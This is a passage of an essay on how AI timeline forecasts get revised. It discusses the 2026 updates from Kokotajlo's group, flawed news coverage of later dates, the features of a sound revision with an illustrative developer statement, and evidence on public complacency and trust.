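In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also acknowledged that its old method was weak and that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. After improving the model, the forecasters felt somewhat more confident in their dates.

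The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), responded to METR's assessment of Anthropic and changed the forecasts much more. It describes a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 per cent chance of reaching this point before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

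The post states its target, the earlier forecast, the cause and the main condition, but readers can't check METR's redacted evidence for the cause. The group also published in a hurry and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Other well-informed people disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and complained that people should have revised their views months earlier. Naam's figures are also evidence against so early a date.

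News coverage handled the later dates worse than the earlier ones. In January 2026 the Guardian reported in a headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. A newsletter, *The Prophecy Industrial Complex*, described the change as a "slip" that the group had "quietly" made, although the forecasters had published it with a new model. The newsletter also dated the original forecast to early 2024, a year too early. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) presented the same revision as news. By then Kokotajlo had twice moved his dates earlier and was giving even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The article also calls 2027 his earlier median, but it was the single year he had considered most likely.

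Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) covered the November change more carefully. It quoted the most alarmed forecasters, but also reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence and that even most people in the field expected the extreme risks to be years away. Reporters tended to treat a later date as an embarrassment for the forecaster, though four articles can't establish a general bias. Such coverage gives forecasters a reason not to publish a later date.

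Whether a forecast seems to have moved earlier or later also depends on the starting point. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus put general AI about 50 years away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that by February 2026 the median date was 2033, two years later than it had been a year before. A headline could accurately describe this as a two-year delay since 2025 or as a date more than 35 years earlier than the one forecast in 2020.

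### What a sound revision contains

First, a revision needs a target that outsiders can check. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is checkable because it requires a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of a job's non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The cost limit matters because a data shortage could leave such a system possible but too expensive to use.

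The wording of a forecast also has to match the question people answered. The institute described one early survey result as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress, but the question had asked them to predict how other panellists would later judge events. After a reader pointed this out, the institute corrected both its report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*.

The revision should then show the old and new forecasts side by side, each with at least two dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution, such as the dates by which advanced AI has a 20 and an 80 per cent chance of arriving, instead of a single median year. After a data shortage, publishing only the median would hide both the unchanged risk of early arrival and the much longer tail of late dates.

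A forecaster who revises a date should give a cause specific enough for a reader to disagree with. "Progress has been slower than expected" could mean a lack of text, chips or money, and each requires different plans. The forecaster should also say in advance what observation would reverse the change, because otherwise they could explain away any later result.

A developer that accepted the illustrative numbers from the earlier example could publish this statement in December 2026:

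> We define advanced AI as a system that does 90 per cent of the tasks in most office jobs as well as a good professional, at no more than five times the cost. We used to give it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by autumn 2028, 50 per cent by the end of 2031 and 90 per cent by the end of 2041. The 10 per cent date is unchanged, but the 50 per cent date is now mid-2032 and the 90 per cent date is now spring 2045. Our forecast assumes no deliberate pause. We expect to run short of new human-written text at the end of 2028. We think there is a 60 per cent chance that this will not slow us, a 30 per cent chance that it will halve what we gain from extra computing power, and a 10 per cent chance that it will remove that gain. If a large training run in 2029 improves as much as we would expect with unlimited new text, we will restore the earlier dates. Our safety work will keep to its present schedule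 because the 10 per cent date has not moved.

A reporter could shorten this to a headline without changing its meaning: "Median delayed seven months; chance of early arrival unchanged."

### Complacency and lost trust

Some people who fear advanced AI worry that governments will relax if forecasters push back their dates. This has happened at least once. After GPT-5's disappointing launch in August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. He was responding to one product launch, and the forecasters have since moved their dates earlier again.

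The evidence from the wider public is more reassuring. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 Americans into four groups. They told three groups that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, and gave the fourth no date. Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss, or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). If early dates don't increase support for precautions, a later date should not reduce it much.

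However, the participants read one short text about jobs, which is a weak test of how a minister would respond to years of news about catastrophic risk. People also worry about AI for reasons other than distant forecasts. In an experiment with more than 10,000 people, described in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, participants worried more about present problems such as bias and disinformation than about future catastrophes, and a data shortage would not remove those present problems.

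Repeated early dates could also lead people to ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American regions with different rates of false tornado warnings. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people than expected, probably because residents had stopped taking warnings seriously. AI forecasts differ because they aren't emergency warnings, and a forecast that gives an event a 30 per cent chance isn't a false alarm if the event doesn't happen, though the public seldom hears the probability. Menon and Zhang's results also suggest that credibility matters. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable.

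There is little sign so far that missed dates have made Americans dismiss AI. In March 2026, 51 per cent told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8 per cent said it was slower. By October, 64 per cent thought it was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). A developer could announce a modest delay without much risk that the public would stop taking AI seriously.

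Forecasters therefore have reason to publish later dates when the evidence supports them, to protect trust, and to include the early end of the range, to guard against complacency. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027 or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. A forecaster who withholds a later date to keep people alert makes it more likely that plans will fail in the second way, and gives officials like Sacks another missed deadline to cite.
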